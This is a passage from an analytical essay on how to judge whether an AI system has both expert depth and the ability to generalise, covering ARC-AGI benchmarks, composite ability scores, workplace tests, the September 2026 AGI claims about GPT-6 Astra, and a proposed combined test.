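The system has generalised in one sense, because neither it nor Chen knew the rules of the private puzzles, and it worked out most of them from a few examples. But Chen knew the grid format, the concepts used and hundreds of public puzzles, and had several years of published solutions to build on. ARC-AGI-2 now has the shared knowledge, rules and methods that make a set of tasks a domain. A high score in the contest is therefore evidence of generalisation to new tasks in that domain, not to a new domain.

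Past entries differ greatly in how they prepared. The 2025 winner relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles, while a program called CompressARC had no training data. It started from nothing on each puzzle, looked for the shortest description of the examples, and solved 20% of the first version's evaluation puzzles with only 76,000 parameters. Because CompressARC had not practised on similar puzzles, its 20% may be better evidence of learning from scratch than a much higher score from a heavily trained system, although its designers did choose a structure that suits coloured grids.

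One way to test whether a solver generalises is to try it in another domain. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, did this with AlexNot, a program that solves ARC-AGI puzzles without a neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. They then made a version that rediscovers differential equations from noisy measurements in physics, biology and business. This change of domain shows that their method is not limited to grids. But Case and Danger adapted the program themselves, so the ability to move between domains was partly theirs. Fields Model and Tufa Labs took the top two places in both 2026 contests, but people may have rebuilt their systems between contests, in which case the teams generalised more than the systems did.

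General-purpose models can also be specialised to one kind of test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. Some of the gap is due to the harness, but it is so large that much of the models' skill at the puzzles probably did not carry over to the games.

Astra's success may have a similar explanation. Its developers had 25 public games to imitate and five months between the launch of ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's release, and outsiders cannot check whether they trained it on thousands of similar games. Scores in the Standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months, a speed consistent with either targeted practice or a broad improvement in the model. Astra's result is strong evidence that it can learn the rules of a new game of this kind, but weaker evidence about domains that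 nobody has turned into a benchmark.

### Other ways to create novelty

A program can generate new tasks at the moment of the test, so that nobody can have seen them. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed such a test in 2010 as a practical test based on Legg and Hutter's universal measure. It draws environments at random, with simple ones more likely, and moves to a more complex environment after a success and a simpler one after a failure. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe called it an anytime test because testers can stop at any time and still have an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer they continue. To be fair, the environments must give an agent that acts at random zero reward on average, and must not let an early mistake ruin the rest of the session.

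In principle, this test works for people, animals and machines, and no developer can prepare for a particular environment. However, when Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a prototype's randomly generated exercises to people and to a simple table-based learning program in *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (2011), the two scored about the same. The program can do little else, so the prototype must have missed most of what enables people to learn new things. Random environments may contain too little of the structure that people are good at finding.

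Procedurally generated worlds have more structure because their designers write the rules and randomise only the details. Procgen, which Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2019, is a set of 16 simple video games whose levels come from a program. Researchers train an agent on a fixed number of levels and test it on others. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. This method has a major advantage over tests of commercial models because the researchers know exactly what the agent trained on. However, it only tests generalisation to new levels of a game the agent has already played.

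A generator can vary the games as well. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), from DeepMind, describes agents trained on about 700,000 games in simulated three-dimensional worlds. The agents could then make progress, without further training, in games their developers had held back, such as hide-and-seek. However many tasks a generator produces, its designers decide in advance how much they can differ. These games all took place in the same kind of world, with similar objects and goals.

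Newly released commercial games are harder to anticipate because their makers have no interest in AI testing. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. Sol could not have read guides to the finished game, but the game is a sequel and Sol had also beaten the original, so most of the strategy may have been familiar even if the exact cards were new.

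| Test | New to the system | What developers can know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | The rule of each hidden puzzle | The format, the concepts and hundreds of similar puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The rules and goal of each hidden game | The controls, the design principles and 25 public games |
| AAAI's 2010 contest | The game, although the system receives its rules | The notation, and that every task is a game |
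| Anytime test | The environment | How the generator works |
| Procgen | The layout of each level | All 16 games |
| *Slay the Spire 2* | A game released after training | The original game and others like it |

In every row, the developers know the format or the type of task. An independent group could remove this advantage by building tasks of a kind it had never announced and using them once. Such a test would be expensive, and it would lose much of its value on the first day because developers could start preparing for the new format. Its results would also be hard to compare with later ones, since each new test would use different tasks. ARC Prize compromises between novelty and comparability by replacing its benchmark every year or so. The first scores on a new format are better evidence of generalisation than later ones, although the 0.26% score at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 was partly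 due to the harness.

### What saturation does not prove

In December 2024, Chollet suggested that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Saturating one benchmark cannot establish this, because somebody may still think of another such task. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that the benchmark will test whether systems can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

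When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when it published Astra's scores. It called the scores meaningful progress towards generalisation, but noted that the benchmark has a narrow scope and a fixed format, and that its games have deterministic rules and a definite goal, unlike much of what people have to learn in the real world.

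## What evidence would show that a system has both?

GPT-6 Astra has scored near the maximum on a hard mathematics test and on a set of unfamiliar games. These scores are evidence of depth in one field and of generalisation across one kind of game, but they do not show whether Astra could become expert in a field for which nobody had prepared it. Several groups have proposed wider assessments that produce a single verdict, which depends heavily on whether each group lets strengths make up for weaknesses.

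### A score built from ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues score systems from 0% to 100% against their standard, a well-educated adult. They divide intelligence into ten abilities using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to more than a century of human test results. They give each ability ten points to prioritise breadth.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
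|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that habit alone cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in attention | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning from recent experience and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
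| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only these two models in August 2026. In principle anyone can score a newer one, because the definition describes tasks instead of fixing a set of questions. Testers can use the best questions available at the time and rephrase them to catch models that have memorised answers, but two graders may give the same model different totals.

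The score measures breadth much better than depth. GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics, although GPT-5 Pro solved only 13% of FrontierMath's hardest problems. Astra solved nearly all of them but could score no higher, because ten is the maximum. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this limit because they want to measure ordinary human cognition rather than specialist skill or economic value. They point out that even a narrow product, such as the iPhone, can earn billions.

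Learning also has little weight. Only on-the-spot reasoning and memory storage deal mainly with new material, so a system with full marks elsewhere and zero in both would still score 80%. The task most like learning an unfamiliar set of rules is a card-sorting test, in which the player has to infer an unstated rule from feedback. It is worth one point, the same as drawing circles quickly with a mouse, and GPT-5 did not earn it.

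GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which means it had to relearn the context in every interaction. Developers work around this by giving models very long inputs, which can hold an entire codebase. They also compensate for unreliable recall by letting models search for facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can create an illusion of generality. In their view, long inputs do not scale to work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

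### How much can a strength make up for?

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the total score can be misleading. A system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on memory storage, and this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores.

If one system scores 57 on all ten abilities and another scores 100 on five and 14 on the rest, both have an arithmetic mean of 57. The even system's geometric and harmonic means are also 57, but the uneven system's are lower. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which for the uneven system equals √(100 × 14), or about 37. The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, which for the uneven system is 10 / (5/100 + 5/14), or about 25.

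All three belong to one family, the generalised means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

The s values are the scores, n is the number of scores, and p sets how much strengths can offset weaknesses. Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, and the limit as p approaches 0 is the geometric mean. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and proposes averaging M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure, the uneven system scores about 39 and the even one scores 57.

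This measure gives 7% for GPT-4's real profile and 24% for GPT-5's. Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58%, one percentage point above the current published total. The geometric mean is 16% and the harmonic mean is practically zero.

Most of GPT-5's fall comes from its zero for memory storage. Fourati simulates a model that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% on that ability. Its arithmetic mean is three points higher than GPT-5's, and its coherence score is more than twice as high, at about 55%. The coherence score also depends on how zeros are handled. The geometric and harmonic means fall to zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Replacing them with 1% instead would raise GPT-5's coherence score from 24% to about 36%.

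A penalty this severe is hard to justify for every ability. An adult with full marks in nine abilities and zero for hearing would score about 38%, yet deaf people learn new professions. A missing ability should count heavily only if other tasks depend on it. Hearing doesn't meet that condition, but memory storage probably does, since nobody can become an expert in a field while forgetting each day's study.

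The result also depends on how finely testers divide the abilities. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean to the skills within each ability, GPT-5's scores drop from 70% to 19% for reasoning and from 60% to about 1% for hearing. Finer divisions make zeros more likely, so a stricter score may depend as much on the list of skills as on the system.

Fourati cites ARC-AGI-2 as support, because versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on it, closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because the percentages are on unrelated scales. Easier or harder grid puzzles would have changed GPT-5's score without changing how balanced its abilities were. Astra has since scored 95% on the same puzzles, but this does not establish that its weakest abilities improved as much.

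The measure is still a useful check on an average. Fourati also applies it to 17 ordinary benchmarks, and models with similar averages again score differently on it. But like the generality measure of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, it covers only the abilities in the test.

### A profile in place of a total

Burnell and colleagues avoid the averaging problem by proposing a profile of ten faculties with no total score. These faculties only partly match the ten abilities above. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (which include planning and self-control). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

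Testers would give the system private tasks in varied formats, and an independent body would audit the tasks and results. A large, broad sample of adults would do the same tasks. For each faculty, the profile gives the percentage of these adults the system outperforms. A system above the median in all ten faculties matches or beats at least half the sample in each, while one below the median in any faculty probably cannot do some things that most people can.

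Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty, but even that result would not establish expert depth, because so few people in the sample are specialists. If 1,000 adults included three contract lawyers, a system could beat 990 people on contract law and still lose to all three lawyers. The framework also gives little space to specialist knowledge, with law, medicine and finance listed as examples within one branch of memory.

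The profile is more informative about learning, because it reports learning separately instead of averaging it with other faculties. The framework lists six kinds of learning, including learning by practice, by watching others and by studying a new language. Strong results on short tasks would make it more likely that a system could succeed in a new field, but would not demonstrate it, since a person can learn a word list or a sorting rule in minutes but needs years to learn organic chemistry. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how each faculty relates to performance in real work.

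They also report large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. The three profiles they published in March 2026 describe hypothetical systems, so the framework sets out how to judge a model but does not yet include a judgement of any real one.

Tools are a further difficulty. If a model can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its searching rather than its memory. A customer may care only whether the answers are right, but anyone who wants to know what the system itself has learned needs a result without search. Testers could run the test both ways.

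### Tests drawn from paid work

A system could also show both depth and breadth by doing many people's jobs. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, uses tasks based on real work products, such as project documents and data analyses (University of Sydney, 2026). The Remote Labor Index takes its tasks from freelance projects. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese analysis of the September claims, describes Agents' Last Exam as covering complex professional tasks and AutomationBench as closer to routine office work.

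Such tests cover what academic examinations leave out. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, is 41% mathematics, and much of the rest is physics, biology and computer science. The University of Sydney warns that the exam is of almost no help in predicting which model would be best at project management or customer service.

The table gives percentages that OpenAI published with Astra in September 2026.

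| Model | Agents' Last Exam | AutomationBench | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.3 | 41.4 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.6 | 18.1 | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not given | 31.4 | 65.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48.7 | 17.4 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5 | 26.9 | 63.6 |

吴 concludes that Astra approaches or exceeds human performance when a task has clear rules and a checkable answer, and often fails when the work is long and its goal is vague. This may be true, and it fits METR's finding that agents do worse when people judge their work as a whole. But these scores are poor evidence for it, because Astra scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of questions with definite answers, than on Agents' Last Exam.

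OpenAI's table has no human baseline for either workplace test. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would be almost human level if experienced office workers scored 45%, but far behind if they scored 95%. A single percentage also doesn't show whether a system is fairly reliable in every occupation or excellent in some and useless in others.

Even perfect scores would not establish generalisation. OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", which is close to the task-based route Ngo described. AutomationBench scores more than doubled between Sol and Astra. Some of that rise may come from better general ability and some from practice at office work, but the scores cannot show how much came from each. Occupation tests are still good evidence of whether a system meets the economic definition of AGI, because that definition does not require a system to learn new occupations.

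Short assignments also omit much of what a job involves. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop that an AI system ran by itself. The system fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. Many new shops lose money under human managers, so the loss alone proves little. But a trial this long can show whether the manager stops repeating a mistake, which a one-day test cannot.

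### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on a list of ten very different tasks. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. According to AGI Society, they said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, and Marcus cited the list when he replied to Huang.

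The variety is valuable because a single product is unlikely to meet eight such demands by accident. But the list combines depth with generalisation, and a system can reach the pass mark while lacking either one. Of the tasks named here, only the video game clearly requires learning a new set of rules, and a system could fail it and still pass overall. No ordinary person could make the Nobel-worthy discovery, so that task tests for something well beyond human generality. Developers can also read the list and prepare their systems for these tasks.

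Astra has arguably completed two of the tasks. It learned the games in ARC-AGI-3, and it formalised the proof that OpenAI announced for the Navier–Stokes problem. Judges would be generous to accept both, because the games are simple and Astra formalised only one proof. Even if they did, Astra would need to complete six more tasks.

AGI Society places this list among older proposals and notes that researchers have no generally accepted test. Nilsson's Employment Test counts the human jobs that a machine can do, so it measures both breadth and depth. In the Robot Student Test, a machine enrols at a university and takes a degree alongside human students. This test comes closest to a joint test, because students start a subject as beginners and finish with considerable depth. But a language model today has probably been trained on the textbooks already, so earning a chemistry degree would show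 its depth in chemistry and very little about its capacity to learn.

### The claims of September 2026

*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman closed Astra's launch on 3 September by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman also suggested that people might look back on Astra as the beginning of that era. Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a role in the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a guiding idea. In an interview quoted by AGI Society, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

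Jensen Huang was less guarded. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports his statement and notes that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he had already made the same declaration earlier in the year, based on popular AI agents. Huang could still be right, but Nvidia's interest in selling chips is a reason to look for independent evidence.

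Neither man named a test, so each definition has to be tried in turn. A GDPval result would be the most direct evidence that Astra meets the economic definition in OpenAI's charter, but OpenAI reported none, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. The scores on the other workplace tests lack human baselines, so they cannot show whether Astra meets that definition. Bauschard reads the evidence as "Proto-AGI", a major advance that does not yet show superiority at most paid work.

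Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make the case stronger under a definition based on learning, although 吴 quotes the ARC Prize team as saying that it does not claim Astra is AGI. According to Huxiu, the shorthand Astra invented for each game did not carry over to other tasks. In the terms of *Physical AI*, this is plasticity without continuity. It suggests Astra can learn a small system of rules quickly, but does not show that it can build up a profession's worth of knowledge.

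How much depth Astra is judged to have also depends on how often it has to succeed. Huxiu reports a time horizon for GPT-6 of 12 hours at 50% reliability, but only 70 minutes at 80%. METR's later tasks suggest a longer horizon of about a working week at 50% reliability, but a similar drop at higher reliability would still matter to an employer.

Disagreement about whether AGI has arrived does not prove that it hasn't, although Huxiu argues that it does because the argument would stop if a system had really crossed the threshold. People who use different definitions can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about what to call it. For example, someone who requires superhuman work and someone who requires efficient learning would still disagree about a system that met only one of these requirements.

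Newer models have improved on some of Astra's results, but researchers still do not agree on whether AGI has arrived. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and DeepMind colleagues including Shane Legg, lists recent AI-written proofs in fluid dynamics and complexity theory, but still treats human-level AGI as a goal that may come within reach in the next decade or less. The proofs evidently did not persuade these researchers that AI had become general.

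Astra therefore has clear depth in mathematics and has learned one kind of unfamiliar game very well. Its depth across occupations is uncertain, and no published result shows it going from beginner to expert in a field new to both Astra and OpenAI.

### A combined test

The following design combines the proposals above with the tests in earlier sections. None of the sources contains the full design, and its numbers are illustrative.

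1. **Choose domains for which developers have prepared.** These might include contract law, organic chemistry and accountancy. Testers write private questions, graded from beginner level to beyond most practitioners, and compare the system with people who work in each field.
2. **Create domains for which nobody has prepared.** An independent group might invent the law of an imaginary country, with conflicting statutes and hundreds of past judgments. Another domain could be a simulated world with its own chemistry, where the only way to learn is to run experiments. Developers hand over the model and its harness before the group reveals anything, so that nobody can build knowledge of the domain into either.
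3. **Train a human comparison group.** An invented domain has no experts, so testers pay adults to study it, including professionals from related fields. Questions that the median learner can answer after 20 hours count as ordinary. Those that only the best tenth can answer after 200 hours count as expert.
4. **Measure learning over time.** The system gets the same materials, tools and opportunities to experiment as the people do. Testers examine it before it starts, at several points during its study and again a month later, after other work and without the original materials. They also record how much experience it used.
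5. **Report every domain separately.** The system attempts each task several times, and testers publish how many it can do reliably. A high average cannot then conceal a domain in which it learned nothing.

The month's delay tests lasting memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero, and prevents a very long input from being mistaken for it. Systems may keep their own notes, as people do. OpenAI's coding product already has a feature that lets Astra write notes and search earlier parts of a long job. Such notes would amount to memory if the system could use them a month later on different problems.

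The table shows how testers could interpret the results. Each figure is an invented percentage of questions that a system answers reliably.

| Expert questions, prepared domains | Ordinary questions, new domains, before study | Ordinary questions, new domains, a month after study | Expert questions, new domains, a month after study | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Depth only |
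| 15 | 5 | 80 | 10 | Generalisation only |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 70 | Both |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Neither, though the system may have breadth |
| 80 | 75 | 80 | 60 | Unclear, because the domains may not have been new |

In the second row, the system becomes competent in new domains but does not master them, like the newcomer at the games club. Only the result in the third row would justify saying that a system has both properties. It requires expert performance in the new domains too, because otherwise a system could qualify by combining trained expertise in old domains with a modest ability to learn, even if it never became expert at anything its developers had not anticipated.

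The last row is a safeguard for when a system does well before it has studied anything. The invented law may be too close to real law, the questions may have leaked, or the system may be exceptionally good at transfer. Professionals from related fields can help test the first explanation, because they should also do well at the start if the domain is familiar. Whatever their results, testers would have to repeat the test with a less familiar domain.

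Using more new domains also makes a lucky pass less likely. Suppose a system can master 60% of the domains that such a group might invent, and the pass mark is 80%. It would pass a test of ten domains about 17% of the time, but a test of thirty only about 2%. Thirty domains with 200 hours of paid study per person would be expensive. Developers could also begin training on imaginary legal systems as soon as testers published the first results, so each later round would need domains of a different kind.
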